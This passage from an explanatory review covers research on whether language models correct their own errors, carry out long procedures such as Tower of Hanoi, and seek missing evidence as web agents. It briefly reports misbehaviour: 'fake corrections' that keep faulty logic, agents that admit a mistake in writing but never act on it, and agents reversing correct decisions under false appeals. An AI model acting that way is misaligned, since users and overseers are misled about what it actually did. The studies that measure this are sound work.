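| DeepSeek V3.1, Humanity's Last Exam | 14% | 17% | 63% | 20% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, Humanity's Last Exam | 34% | 16% | 27% | 35% |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview, BBEH (open questions) | 81% | 9% | 0.5% | 82% |

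On SAT, DeepSeek V3.1 clearly distinguished good answers from bad ones. On Humanity's Last Exam, it abandoned most of its right answers, but its score still rose because it had so few to lose. A higher score after revision is therefore weak evidence that a model can recognise its mistakes. Across the subtasks of BBEH, gains tended to be larger where AI judges rated answers as easier to verify, with a rank correlation of 0.65.

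More recent models still benefit from some prompts but not others. *Agent-Guided Process Verification for Mathematical Self-Correction* (2026) tested five existing self-correction methods on 170 problems with four models, including DeepSeek V4-Pro and GPT-5.6 Luna. The best method, Self-Refine, raised average accuracy from 42.2% to 50.3%, while the worst lowered it to 39.6%. Because the models began with more wrong answers than right ones, these averages also can't show how well the models distinguished right answers from wrong ones.

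*Illusions of reflection* (Weatherhead, Salim and Belbasis, 2025) tested self-correction on an open-ended task, where work is harder to check than a formula. Eight leading models of the time, including o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, wrote new trick questions for a psychological test. Each question needed a tempting wrong answer and a single right one, and it couldn't copy a known question. Only 59 of the first 256 attempts were valid. The researchers then told each model which questions had failed, had it explain why and write advice for avoiding the problem, and asked for replacements. The average share of valid questions rose from 23% to 44%, but in 97 of 120 cases with a classified fault, the model repeated the same kind of fault despite its own advice. Some repetition would happen by chance if one fault was very common. Models marketed for reasoning did no better than the others.

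### Errors that researchers plant

Models do much better when someone else inserts the error into their reasoning. In *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026) took chains of thought from nine open reasoning models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters and interrupted them at five points. They inserted a wrong step, a false mathematical claim, a paragraph from Wikipedia or some other disturbance, and let the model continue from there eight times. A model passed if at least five of the eight continuations reached the right answer.

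Nearly all the models passed nearly all the time on mathematics, science and logic, and the smallest did worst. In one case, the inserted text contained a false rule about multiplying two-digit numbers by 9. The model wrote "Wait, no, that's not quite right" and went back to the wording of the problem. The strongest models stayed above 99% accuracy even after five inserted wrong steps, with some of their own reasoning between the steps.

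Recovering from a wrong step made the chains 9% to 32% longer on average for eight of the nine models. The paper's headline figure of more than 200% applies to the Wikipedia paragraphs. The ninth model, Phi-4-reasoning-plus, wrote about five times as much as before even when the inserted step was correct, so its figures don't show how much length recovery adds.

Expressions of doubt increased right after an insertion and returned to their usual level within about five sentences. When another model paraphrased the chain in more assertive language, expressions of doubt fell by half, the chains usually became shorter, and accuracy dropped more consistently than after any other change. This suggests that expressing doubt contributes to accuracy, although a paraphrase changes more than the tone. Forcing the model to write "Wait" after a wrong step raised the pass rate on logic problems by less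 than one point, probably because most models were already recovering without it. When the insertion was instead the opening of an unrelated chain, placed near the start, forcing "Wait" raised the pass rate by about 20 points.

The pass rate depended most on which model continued the chain. QwQ-32B passed 97% of the time when it took over an interrupted chain from the 1.5-billion-parameter model. The small model passed 67% of the time when it took over from QwQ-32B, about the same as with its own chains. A strong model may therefore recover by solving the problem again, without working out what was wrong with the inserted step.

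### Why a model's own errors are harder

The planted errors were in problems that all nine models had already solved. A model's own error often comes from a gap in its knowledge or a misreading, and the same misreading can spoil the check. *Reinforcing Step-level Reasoning for Effective Self-Correction in LLMs* (2026) gives an example from a small Qwen2 model. A custodian has five eight-hour days to clean 80 classrooms, at 15 minutes each, and the question is what percentage of the day this takes. The model misread the question, divided the 20 hours of cleaning by a single eight-hour day, and got 250%. It wrote that a percentage of the day can't be more than 100 and that there must be a mistake, but then repeated the same division several times.

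The 250% made the error visible. *Understanding Reasoning in LLMs through Strategic Information Allocation under Uncertainty* (2026) distinguishes reactive correction, which follows a visible contradiction or failed check, from proactive correction, in which a model questions a step without any visible sign of error. Proactive correction was largely absent from ordinary language models but appeared consistently in reasoning models such as Qwen3-14B. Models still recovered from errors mainly through reactive correction, which can't begin if the error produces no contradiction. A planted step tends to contradict the text around it, but a model's own misreading may be consistent with the rest of its reasoning.

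*FoE* (2026) describes "fake correction", in which a model rewords a faulty step and then continues with the same faulty logic. Fake corrections and outright refusals to correct were more common in a chain's later solutions than in its first.

A model can also overlook an error in its own text that it would correct in someone else's. *Self-Correction Bench* (2025) tested this by placing identical errors in both. As *Spectral Origins of the Self-Correction Blind Spot in Autoregressive Generation* (2026) summarises the results, 14 open models had an average "blind spot" of 64.5%, and adding the word "Wait" reduced it by 89.3%. For Claude Sonnet 4, the blind spot was 41.4%. The models evidently had the knowledge to correct these errors but needed a prompt to use it. *Self-Correction Bench* attributes this to training data with few examples of people correcting themselves. Reasoning models have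 seen many such examples and write "wait" unprompted, so they should have less of this problem, though the word won't help a model that has misread the question.

### The newest models

*AhaPro* (Guo, Qin and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 recent models on 400 rebus puzzles, which represent a word or phrase through pictures, characters and their arrangement. Solvers often have to abandon their first reading of a clue. The team compared the first answer in each visible chain of thought with the last one.

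| Model | Right at first | Wrong answers repaired | Right answers spoiled | Right at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 Max | 50.0% | 22.8% | 5.9% | 58.4% |
| Kimi K3 | 52.5% | 11.8% | 5.3% | 55.3% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 42.2% | 4.0% | 4.1% | 42.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 14.6% | 6.5% | 5.4% | 19.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 4.5% | 11.9% | 0.0% | 15.9% |

Every model in the study finished with more right answers than it started with, so revising within the chain helped somewhat. But even Qwen 3.8 Max left more than three quarters of its wrong first answers uncorrected. The figures for the closed models are much less informative. GPT-5.6 Sol's visible text averaged 105 characters per puzzle, and its percentages are consistent with a sample of only about 44 puzzles. Any corrections it made in its hidden reasoning would not appear in these figures.

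Models often recognised a problem without solving it. Qwen 3.7 Plus pointed out a conflict between its answer and the clues in 78% of its chains, but revised effectively in fewer than half of those. Some models also found better interpretations and then dropped them. ByteDance's Doubao 2.1 Pro dropped 653 of the 1,084 it found.

To test whether a model's earlier text kept it from correcting a mistake, the team collected reasoning chains in which two Qwen models had mentioned a conflict while favouring a wrong answer. Each model then continued from either its earlier reasoning or only the puzzle and a description of the conflict.

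| | Kept the same wrong answer | Reached the right answer |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.7 Plus, with earlier reasoning | 56.7% | 10.0% |
| Qwen 3.7 Plus, without it | 25.0% | 18.3% |
| Qwen 3.8 Max, with earlier reasoning | 47.7% | 11.4% |
| Qwen 3.8 Max, without it | 9.1% | 15.9% |

The earlier reasoning made the models more likely to stick with their first idea. Without it, they mostly switched to a different wrong answer, so knowing what to reject was only a small part of the task. In a separate test, a written description of the picture raised accuracy by 10 to 16 points, which suggests that the models had often misread the image, an error they couldn't have fixed by rereading their own text.

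### Correction with outside feedback

A failed action or an unexpected result can reveal an agent's mistake, so the agent doesn't have to rely on rereading. *How Humans Learn Unfamiliar Worlds* (2026) examined people and models playing ARC-AGI-3, a set of games whose rules the player has to discover. In 119 successful runs, the models accepted 593 wrong conclusions about the rules and later corrected 451 of them, or 76%. The human players corrected 11 of 15. The models' correction rate might be much lower in unsuccessful runs, since an uncorrected mistake can make a run fail.

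In *When to Intervene?* (2026), agents recovered from an average of 71.9% of their errors in successful runs and 37.8% in unsuccessful ones. When agents recovered from only some of their errors, they completed the task about as often as when they recovered from none, so one remaining error was often enough to make the task fail.

*SecondChance* (2026) reports the least encouraging figures. It includes an analysis of 57 points where an agent had made an error that the researchers had shown could be fixed. On two sets of tool-use tasks, the best of 12 models completed 54% of the recoveries when given a plan, and six models completed fewer than 10%. Without a plan, nine of the 12 corrected nothing. Feedback makes an error easier to find, but the agent still has to look for it and undo its effects.

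### Training models to correct themselves

Developers can also train models directly to correct mistakes. *Reinforcing Step-level Reasoning for Effective Self-Correction in LLMs* trained seven models of 7 to 14 billion parameters in two stages. The first stage trained each model to prefer a correct next step over a wrong one. The second started from a chain that already contained a wrong step, and trained the model to prefer a continuation that flagged and fixed the mistake over one that continued without correcting it.

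The full training raised average accuracy by 1.1 points on MATH and 0.7 on GSM8K. An established method much like the first stage alone raised it by 0.9 and 0.3 points, so learning to correct seems to have added only a few tenths of a point. Adding GPT-4o's explanations of each error increased the full training's gains to 1.4 and 0.9 points.

Llama 3.1 8B caught more errors but scored lower on MATH when trained with two earlier methods than with the new ones. It flagged 50% and 55% of wrong steps with the earlier methods, and 33% and 36% with the new ones. Its MATH scores were 48.5% and 48.7% with the earlier methods, below the original model's 50.4%, and 51.0% and 51.7% with the new ones. The paper suggests that the earlier methods taught the model to follow a template for correction, even when there was nothing to correct.

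A model can also learn when to reflect. *OPD-Aha* (2026) tracked a model that was learning from a teacher model how to reason about images. Early in training, words of reflection became more likely everywhere. Later the increase faded in most places but remained strong just before the points where reflection was needed.

Training on chains full of rechecking may help by improving a model's first answer rather than its ability to correct mistakes. Kang and colleagues fine-tuned two models on correct solutions cut off at different points, from the first candidate answer to the sixth, using the same number of training tokens each time. Models trained on the longest versions scored about 4 points higher than those trained on the shortest. Better first answers accounted for 3.75 points of the gain, and revisions accounted for 0.3.

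## Can a model carry out a long procedure, or does it recall familiar ones?

Some investigations involve hundreds of routine steps, such as checking every entry in a log, and a single slip can spoil the result. A model may complete them by applying a general procedure throughout, or by piecing together solutions like those in its training data. The transcripts could look much the same until the task became longer or less familiar than anything the model had seen. *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, Apple, June 2025) reported that reasoning models' accuracy fell to almost zero on puzzles with simple rules once the puzzles were big enough.

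### Four puzzles of adjustable size

The team wanted problems that it could make harder in small steps without changing the rules, and chose four:

- Tower of Hanoi: move a stack of disks from the first of three pegs to the third, one disk at a time, never placing a disk on a smaller one.
- Checker Jumping: make red and blue checkers swap sides along a line with one empty space, by sliding forward or jumping over one checker of the other colour.
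- River Crossing: take pairs of actors and agents across a river in a small boat, never leaving an actor with someone else's agent unless the actor's own agent is there.
- Blocks World: rearrange stacks of blocks into a given pattern, moving only the top block of a stack.

The models had to write out every move without running code. A simulator checked each move, and a single illegal one made the solution wrong. Each model attempted each puzzle size 25 times. The team compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet with and without extended thinking, compared DeepSeek-R1 with the non-reasoning model DeepSeek-V3, and also tested o3-mini.

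On the smallest puzzles, the ordinary models matched or beat the reasoning models and used fewer tokens. On medium-sized ones, the reasoning models did clearly better. Beyond a certain size, which depended on the model and the puzzle, both kinds scored almost zero.

As the puzzles grew, the reasoning models at first wrote more thinking tokens. Near the point where their accuracy collapsed, they began to write fewer, although they had most of their token budget left. The drop was largest in o3-mini and smaller in Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Shojaee and colleagues also put an algorithm for solving the puzzle in the prompt, but the models still failed at about the same puzzle size. The team concluded that the models had not developed a general ability to solve such problems.

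### How fast the Tower of Hanoi grows

To move n disks, a solver first moves the n − 1 smaller disks to the spare peg, then moves the largest disk, and then moves the smaller ones back on top of it. If M(n) is the smallest number of moves, then

M(n) = 2 × M(n − 1) + 1 = 2ⁿ − 1

Each extra disk therefore roughly doubles the length of the answer. The table uses an estimate of ten tokens per move from *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025), a rebuttal of Apple's paper. Anthropic's model Claude Opus wrote most of the rebuttal. The last column assumes that a model gets each move right 99.9% of the time.

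| Disks | Moves | Tokens for the list of moves | Chance of no mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 7 | 70 | 99.3% |
| 5 | 31 | 310 | 96.9% |
| 8 | 255 | 2,550 | 77.5% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 10,230 | 35.9% |
| 12 | 4,095 | 40,950 | 1.7% |
| 13 | 8,191 | 81,910 | 0.03% |

### Did the models run out of room?

Claude and the DeepSeek models had a limit of 64,000 tokens, enough to list the moves for a 12-disk puzzle but not a 13-disk one. Lawsen argued that this made some failures inevitable, and Apple's team dropped the puzzles above 12 disks from a revised version of its paper. But the models had already begun to fail at seven or eight disks. On the ten-disk puzzle, which takes 1,023 moves, they typically made their first wrong move after about 100.

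Lawsen accepts that the collapse comes well before the limit, and suggests that the models decided to stop early. In one replication, a model stopped partway through a Hanoi solution "to avoid making this too long". Stopping early could explain an incomplete list of moves, and perhaps the drop in thinking tokens, but not a wrong move a tenth of the way through.

*Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues, 2025) tested the length explanation by asking Gemini 2.5 Pro for only a few moves at a time, starting each request from the position it had reached. The model still failed at about eight disks and above. It also used fewer tokens per request once the puzzle was too hard, so the drop in effort doesn't seem to come only from the length of the full answer.

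Keeping track of the disks doesn't seem to be the whole difficulty either. *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks* (Su, Marques and colleagues, 2025) tested two models with an interface that carried out each move, blocked illegal ones and reported the new position. With this interface, the models failed on smaller puzzles than when they wrote the whole solution at once, often because they kept returning to earlier positions. The result is weak evidence about reasoning models, because the team tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek V3.1 without their thinking modes and ran each test only once.

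Lawsen also asked several models, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet and o3, for a short program that prints the solution for 15 disks. Nearly all the programs were correct, though Lawsen ran only a few trials. The models evidently knew the method, but the test doesn't show that they could carry it out, because the computer running the program would make all 32,767 moves. Shojaee and colleagues point out that such programs probably appear in the training data, so a model could have recalled one.

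### Impossible crossings and the ban on code

Lawsen's objection to the River Crossing test is right. With a boat that holds three people, the puzzle has no solution for six or more pairs, yet Apple counted the models' answers to those cases as failures. The revised paper leaves those cases out, calling them "less suitable" without saying that they were impossible.

The objection doesn't apply to the smaller crossings. The models Apple tested mostly failed from three pairs onward, sometimes making their first mistake as early as the fourth trip, although three pairs need only 11 trips. But not every reasoning model of the time failed this way. When Dellibarda Varela and colleagues gave Gemini 2.5 Pro only solvable crossings, it had little trouble with boats for two or four people, and reliably took 100 pairs across in a boat for four. It struggled most with four or five pairs in a boat for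 three. The researchers think these puzzles are hard because they have few valid solutions, so the number of moves is a poor measure of difficulty.

*A Comment On "The Illusion of Thinking"* (Khan, Madhavan and Natarajan, 2025) argues that the original study's main flaw was its ban on code. Without tools, OpenAI's o4-mini failed to solve a river-crossing puzzle with five pairs and a boat that holds three, and it sometimes called such solvable puzzles "logically impossible". With Python, it solved that puzzle and then one with 20 pairs and a boat that holds four. Its first plan for the larger puzzle was wrong, but it found the error by running a simulation and switched to a plan that worked. GPT-4o, which isn't a reasoning model, also had Python but failed to detect that its solution was invalid.

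o4-mini's session is a good example of a model testing an idea and acting on the result, but it is a single case. The size of the puzzle is also less impressive than it looks, because Gemini 2.5 Pro solved crossings with the same kind of boat and five times as many pairs without code. Shojaee and colleagues reply that they wanted to test the models' own reasoning, just as a teacher may ask students to integrate by hand when software could do it. Access to code changes what a system can achieve, which matters to anyone who uses one, but it doesn't show whether the model can follow the steps itself.

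### Small errors over many steps

Much of the collapse may come from the growing chance of an error as the number of moves increases. If a model gets each move right with probability p, and the errors are independent, its chance of completing m moves without a mistake is pᵐ. Khan and colleagues point out that even with 99.99% accuracy per move, a model would complete a 13-disk puzzle only 44% of the time.

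Apple's results for DeepSeek-R1 fit this pattern quite well. R1 solved 18.2% of its eight-disk puzzles, which corresponds to about 99.3% accuracy per move. At that accuracy, it would solve only 3% of nine-disk puzzles. So a fall to almost zero with one more disk doesn't mean that the model has suddenly lost an ability.

A constant error rate can't explain everything, though. Claude 3.7 Sonnet sometimes made its first mistake before move 50 with 12 disks, but got through more than 100 moves with 10. If errors were equally likely at every move, the number of disks wouldn't affect when the first error came. And a model with R1's accuracy on Hanoi moves would complete 11 river crossings about 93% of the time, so small errors would rarely add up to a failure there.

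Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, argue that the models Apple tested had the plan but failed to carry it out. To study execution separately, they gave models a list of common five-letter words, each with a number between −99 and 99, and then told them which words' numbers to add to a running total. The task required no planning or recall of facts, and because the numbers were random, the models couldn't have learned the totals in training.

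If accuracy per step is constant, the number of steps a model can complete half the time is

H = ln(0.5) / ln(p)

If accuracy per step stays constant and a single error fails the task, a model with 99% accuracy has about an even chance of completing 69 steps, and one with 99.9% accuracy has the same chance of completing 693. A small improvement in accuracy can therefore greatly lengthen the tasks a model can handle. In practice, accuracy per step fell as the task went on, partly because ordinary models made more mistakes after seeing their own earlier ones. Reasoning models weren't affected by their earlier mistakes in this way. DeepSeek-V3 couldn't complete even four steps when it had to answer directly, whereas R1 managed more than 100 in a single turn, Claude Sonnet 4 managed 432 and GPT-5 more than 2,100.

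These results show that by 2025 the best reasoning model could follow a simple procedure for a long time. They don't show that it could solve an 11-disk Tower of Hanoi puzzle, which needs 2,047 moves, because adding numbers doesn't require keeping track of three pegs.

A scaffold can extend the number of steps much further. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) describes a system that completed a 20-disk puzzle, which takes 1,048,575 moves, without a mistake. The system asked for one move per model call, repeated the request until one answer led the others by a set number of votes, and discarded responses that showed signs of trouble. No single model call had to sustain the procedure, because the scaffold kept it going.

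The distinction between knowing a method and executing it also matters for interpreting Apple's experiment with supplied algorithms. The models probably knew the Hanoi method already, so repeating it in the prompt added little. Apple's team therefore ran the same test on Checker Jumping, which is less familiar, and again saw little improvement. But the algorithm it supplied for that puzzle was a search that tries possible moves and backs out of dead ends. The model still had to find the solution, often by trying many more moves than the solution contains. The Hanoi result is good evidence of a problem with execution, but the Checker Jumping result is much weaker evidence of whether models can follow prescribed steps.

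### Outside the training patterns

People outside AI companies don't know exactly which puzzles a commercial model saw in training. To avoid this problem, researchers at Arizona State University trained a model from scratch for *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?* Goedecke describes and criticises the experiment in *Is chain-of-thought AI reasoning a mirage?* The model had about 600,000 parameters and learned to transform strings of letters. One operation might move each letter forward by one, so applying it twice to A B C D gives B C D E and then C D E F. The training examples included these intermediate strings as a chain of thought.

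The model did poorly when the test departed from its training. Given a new combination of operations it had learned separately, it tended to follow a similar combination from the training data. Its accuracy also fell when a problem had slightly more steps than the training examples, or when the researchers added a meaningless symbol. A little more training fixed each failure, but only for the particular pattern in the new examples. The researchers concluded that chains of thought copy patterns from training and don't reflect logical inference.

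Goedecke objects that a model this small can't stand in for a large one. It has less than a millionth as many parameters as Kimi-K2.6, and it has no language, so it can't write that an approach has failed and that it should try another. The letter task also has only one path to the answer, so Goedecke calls it computation rather than reasoning. People also reason badly outside their own fields, and the study didn't compare the model with people.

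The objection about size is strong. The experiment shows that training on worked steps can produce a model that imitates them without learning a general method, but it does not show that large models work the same way. The distinction between reasoning and computation matters less here. Tal Linzen, a researcher at New York University and Google whose laboratory has published results similar to Apple's, told Quanta Magazine that an AI system should be able to apply an algorithm reliably, whatever that ability is called.

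A Harvard study used much larger models, though still in an artificial setting. In *Boule or Baguette?*, Tong, Çakar and Pehlevan (2026) fine-tuned pre-trained models from the Qwen2.5-Coder, Gemma 3 and Llama 3 families to judge whether statements in formal logic were true. One version of each model learned to write a proof before its verdict, while the other learned to give the verdict directly. The team trained both versions on statements with proofs up to the median length, then tested them on statements with longer proofs.

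The dataset contained over 23 million statements in four groups. Two groups had many different statements, most of which took few steps to prove. The other two were less varied, and one of them consisted of variations on the pigeonhole principle (if there are more pigeons than holes, at least two pigeons must share a hole). Some of these variations need extremely long proofs.

Writing a proof generally helped on the two broad groups of statements, especially in larger models. On the two narrow groups, models that answered directly did better, by as much as 50 percentage points for a 7-billion-parameter model on the pigeonhole statements. This is surprising because working step by step should help most on problems that need many steps. The models that wrote proofs generally gave fewer wrong verdicts, but they often reached no verdict on deep problems. The Kempner Institute's *Boule or Baguette?*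 (2026), a summary by two of the researchers, suggests that long working dilutes the information the model needs.

The models that answered directly had no room to work through a long proof, so they probably relied on some regularity in the statements. Their success doesn't show that they carried out the procedure internally. The proofs came from a search program, and the models learned to copy them without reinforcement learning. A model that had learned to choose its own steps might avoid getting lost or find a shorter argument.

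### Recall prompted by written steps

Kambhampati's hypothesis that models perform "approximate retrieval" would connect many of these findings. In the interview with Quanta Magazine, he placed this process between pattern matching and reasoning, but closer to pattern matching. On this view, a model assembles a plausible solution from pieces that resemble its training data, and the tokens it writes first make useful pieces more likely to come up. Training on tasks with checkable answers gives the model more examples of what successful steps look like, without necessarily teaching it the algorithm behind them. Kambhampati calls the limit of this ability the "inference horizon" and thinks Apple's puzzles exposed it.

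If models recall familiar procedures, their success should depend more on how familiar a problem is than on how many steps it takes. Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved the five-disk Hanoi puzzle, which takes 31 moves, almost every time, but failed the 11-move river crossing. Shojaee and colleagues suggest that the web contains few examples of larger river crossings, which fits the hypothesis. Gemini's success on a river crossing with 100 pairs is harder to explain this way, since the model is unlikely to have seen the full solution. It must have extended a pattern well beyond the usual examples, although the pattern may have been repetitive enough to make this easy.

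The hypothesis also implies that the written steps can be useful without being correct, as with the models that learned from records of the wrong maze. It also suggests that models should make mistakes when a familiar problem is changed to look different, or when it looks the same but what it requires has changed. *The Riddle Riddle* (2026) found that language models respond to how problems look, not what they require. It tested nine models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, all without extended thinking, so the result may not apply to reasoning models.

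Melanie Mitchell's group at the Santa Fe Institute studied reasoning models using visual puzzles that resemble analogies. According to Quanta Magazine, the models could do very well on them by using "surface-level 'shortcuts'". In an invented example, a puzzle shows several grids in which the largest shape always turns blue. If the largest shape is also on the left every time, a model could follow the rule "turn the shape on the left blue" and get full marks, but it would fail as soon as the largest shape appeared on the right. This kind of shortcut differs from retrieval, because the model may have worked out the rule from the grids in front of it. But both can produce a correct answer that is poor evidence of how the model will do on the next problem.

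The best evidence against approximate retrieval would be a model following a newly invented set of rules for hundreds of steps as reliably as it follows a familiar set. GPT-5's performance on the running totals is a partial example, because it couldn't have retrieved the totals, but looking up and adding numbers are both very familiar operations.

Another approach is to remove a procedure from a model's memory and see whether the model can work it out again. *Can Large Language Models Reinvent Foundational Algorithms?* (2026) did this with well-known algorithms, including Dijkstra's method for finding the shortest route through a network. In one session, a small Qwen model that had unlearned the method proposed its central idea, always choosing the place with the smallest current distance, but then wrote that this was the same as Prim's algorithm, which solves a different problem. Without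 feedback from a program that checked its attempts, the model's outputs became shorter and contained fewer ideas over successive rounds, much like the falling effort in Apple's puzzles.

The hypothesis is hard to test partly because Kambhampati allows that models can combine pieces in new ways. If the pieces are small enough, such as single arithmetic steps, combining them correctly is hard to distinguish from reasoning. Models have solved open mathematical problems, so they can't have looked up the finished solutions, but they may have assembled them from known techniques. The hypothesis would be easier to test if it specified in advance how far a model could go beyond its training examples.

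### What newer models can do

Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI told Quanta Magazine that Apple's results were wrong and came from a training quirk in models that are now obsolete. He said models from GPT-5.5 onward "do not suffer from this issue", and that it would be interesting to revisit the results. The article gives no puzzle scores to support his claim about newer models, and no one appears to have published a rerun of Apple's puzzles on GPT-5.5 or a later model.

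*Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models* (2026) extended Apple's approach to nine kinds of puzzle, including the Tower of Hanoi. It tested models including Gemini 3 Pro Preview and GPT-5 Pro, so its results can't settle a claim about GPT-5.5 and its successors.

Bubeck may well be right about the newest models, since GPT-5 could keep a running total for much longer than models from a few months earlier. But a higher score on the same puzzles wouldn't show whether Bubeck or Kambhampati is right, because Kambhampati also accepts that newer models have extended the inference horizon. A more useful rerun would include unfamiliar puzzles with solutions of the same length and record where the first mistake came. A model that had learned to apply rules in general should do about as well on the unfamiliar puzzles as on the familiar ones.

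Long tasks remain difficult for recent agents even when they can run code. *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench 2.0* (2026) tested agents on long command-line tasks, and GPT-5.6 Sol completed 32 of 77. On reconstruction tasks, half of its commands in the first 40 steps of longer runs repeated an earlier one. The share was 28% for the newer GPT-6 Astra, which solved such tasks in a median of 37 steps, compared with 67 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Some repetition is sensible, such as rerunning a test after changing a program. The benchmark's tasks also require planning and specialist knowledge, so a failure doesn't necessarily mean that the agent lost track of a long procedure.

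## Do models look for the information they lack?

An agent that repeats a command usually learns nothing new from it. If it can take only a limited number of steps, it should choose the questions and tests from which it can expect to learn the most. Statisticians measure this by expected information gain, the average amount by which an answer reduces uncertainty.

### What a question is worth

Suppose a detective has eight suspects and thinks them all equally likely. The usual measure of uncertainty is entropy, in bits:

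H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

Here pᵢ is the probability that suspect i is guilty. For eight equally likely suspects, H is 3 bits. The gain from a question is the entropy before it minus the average entropy after it:

Expected information gain = H(before) − Σ P(answer) × H(after that answer)

The detective could ask a witness whether the culprit was left-handed, as four of the suspects are. Either answer leaves four suspects, or 2 bits, so the question gains 1 bit. Or the detective could ask whether it was the gardener. A yes, with a probability of 1/8, settles the case, while a no leaves seven suspects, or 2.81 bits:

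3 − (1/8 × 0 + 7/8 × 2.81) = 0.54 bits

A detective who can always halve the list needs three questions. One who goes through the suspects by name needs 4.4 on average.

Which question is better depends on what the detective already knows. Asking a question gains nothing if the detective already has the answer. If earlier evidence makes the gardener 50% likely to be the culprit and the other seven suspects share the rest equally, asking whether the gardener did it gains 1 bit, while asking about left-handedness gains only 0.86 bits, assuming the gardener is left-handed.

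The formula leaves out cost, and it counts information that couldn't change the decision. It also requires the probability of every possible answer, which testers rarely have for a web page or a medical test. The studies below therefore use substitutes, such as whether an agent opened the pages it needed or how much it spent on tests.

### Decisive evidence on another page

Sakib and colleagues built a benchmark called MIRAGE to test this kind of search in web agents. In 300 of its 750 tasks, the agent reviews edits to Wikipedia articles. In another 300 it handles refunds and suspected fraud in an online shop, and in the remaining 150 it moderates posts on a copy of a Reddit-style forum.

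The first page is often misleading. In one shop task, a customer wants a refund because the wrong product arrived. The customer has returned 15 of 30 orders, which looks like "wardrobing", or buying goods to use and then return. But the order history shows that every return was an exchange for another size, so the shop should approve the refund. The request doesn't tell the agent to open the order history.

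The benchmark scores each session in three ways:

- Investigation is the share of the required pages that the agent opened.
- Reasoning is DeepSeek-V3.2's grade, from 0 to 1, for the agent's stated reasons.
- Decision is 1 for the best action, 0.8 for an acceptable alternative and 0 for anything else.

These are the averages for eight models, including GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3.1 Pro:

| Type of task | Investigation | Reasoning | Decision |
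|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 29.7% | 37.1% | 53.9% |
| Online shop | 37.7% | 31.2% | 41.2% |
| Reddit | 48.7% | 26.2% | 64.9% |

The results come from a sample of 115 of the 750 tasks (35 on Wikipedia, 50 in the shop and 30 on Reddit). With 50 tasks, one model's score has a margin of error of roughly 14 points either way, so most differences between the models mean little. Patterns that appear in nearly all eight models are more reliable.

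The investigation score can also include credit for a page the agent didn't choose to open, because the system opens the first page and that page can be one of the required ones. On a Wikipedia task, an agent that opens nothing else scores 33% if three articles are required and 25% if four are. The models' Wikipedia scores ranged from 28.6% to 33.3%, about what they would have got by opening no other pages.

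In the paper's appendix, Sakib and colleagues recalculated the scores, leaving out one required page at a time. For all eight models, the lowest Wikipedia score averaged 0.0%. An agent that had opened two required pages would still have received credit for one of them, so these agents evidently never reached a second required article. In the shop, the lowest scores averaged between 4% and 47%, depending on the model, so agents there looked beyond the first page.

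### Why decisions score higher than reasons

Sakib and colleagues report that decisions outscored reasoning in 22 of 24 combinations, but that count seems to be one too high. Their results table shows 21, with exceptions for Mistral Large on Wikipedia and for GPT-5.1 and Mistral Small 4 in the shop. The pattern is strong with either count, and the scoring explains part of it.

An agent has to cite specific facts to score well on reasoning, and many of those facts are on pages it never opened. Its decision score depends only on picking the right action from a list of four to eight, and a first impression is sometimes enough for that. In cases of real wardrobing, the high return rate suggests the right action, and the agents averaged 73.5% on decisions. Relying on the return rate would also lead them to refuse the customer who was only exchanging sizes.

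The gap was widest on some of the Reddit tasks. When the answer depended on a user's earlier posts, the agents scored 70.8% for decisions and 5.0% for reasoning. When a picture contradicted the text of a post, they scored 64.2% and 1.5%. The agents worked only with the text of each page, so they probably couldn't see the pictures. An agent could still correctly decide to remove a post about a fire beside the Eiffel Tower because it sounded like a hoax, without knowing that the picture showed a tower in Osaka.

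Partial credit also widens the gap between decision and reasoning scores. If only the best action counted, Qwen-3 235B's decision score on Wikipedia would fall 27.4 points, from 61.7% to about 34%, slightly below its reasoning score of 36.6%. But many actions that earn partial credit are cautious, such as passing the case to a person. An agent that does this because it lacks evidence has made a sensible decision, even if it should have looked further.

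Agents can also open the right pages and still make bad decisions. When they had to check Reddit posts against their original sources, they opened 75% of the required pages, their best result on Reddit, but scored only 40.4% for decisions. They did worst on Wikipedia edits by several accounts working together, scoring 10.2% for decisions. To detect the coordination, an agent has to compare the accounts and the times of their edits, which no single article shows.

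### What hints change

Sakib and colleagues ran the tasks again with hints about where to look, such as telling the agent to check a user's actual comments. The average scores changed by the following numbers of percentage points:

| Type of task | Investigation | Reasoning | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | +3.2 | +4.6 | 0.0 |
| Online shop | +16.0 | +7.7 | +11.4 |
| Reddit | +9.0 | +6.2 | +7.9 |

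In the shop and on Reddit, the agents could find more of the evidence than they had looked for unprompted, and finding it helped them decide. The gains are probably somewhat inflated, because the comparison uses whichever of two kinds of hint worked better for each model and type of task.

Sakib and colleagues draw a different conclusion about Wikipedia. Because investigation and reasoning improved but decisions didn't, they argue that agents fail when the evidence they find contradicts a convincing first impression, which they call "Collapse under Contradiction". This is doubtful because investigation rose by only 3.2 points. With three or four required articles per task, that is about one extra article for every ten tasks. In most cases the agents still hadn't opened the article with the contradicting evidence, so we can't infer much from their decisions about how they would have handled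 it. Sakib and colleagues acknowledge that confirming their explanation would take an experiment that varies the strength of the contradiction.

Another test gave agents new information without a search. After an agent had decided a shop or Reddit case, a user appealed. False appeals led the GPT model to reverse 60% of its correct decisions and Gemini to reverse 52%. Neither model fully corrected a wrong decision when an appeal included genuine evidence. In some cases, agents admitted the mistake in writing but never issued the refund or lifted the ban.

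### Facts that no page contained

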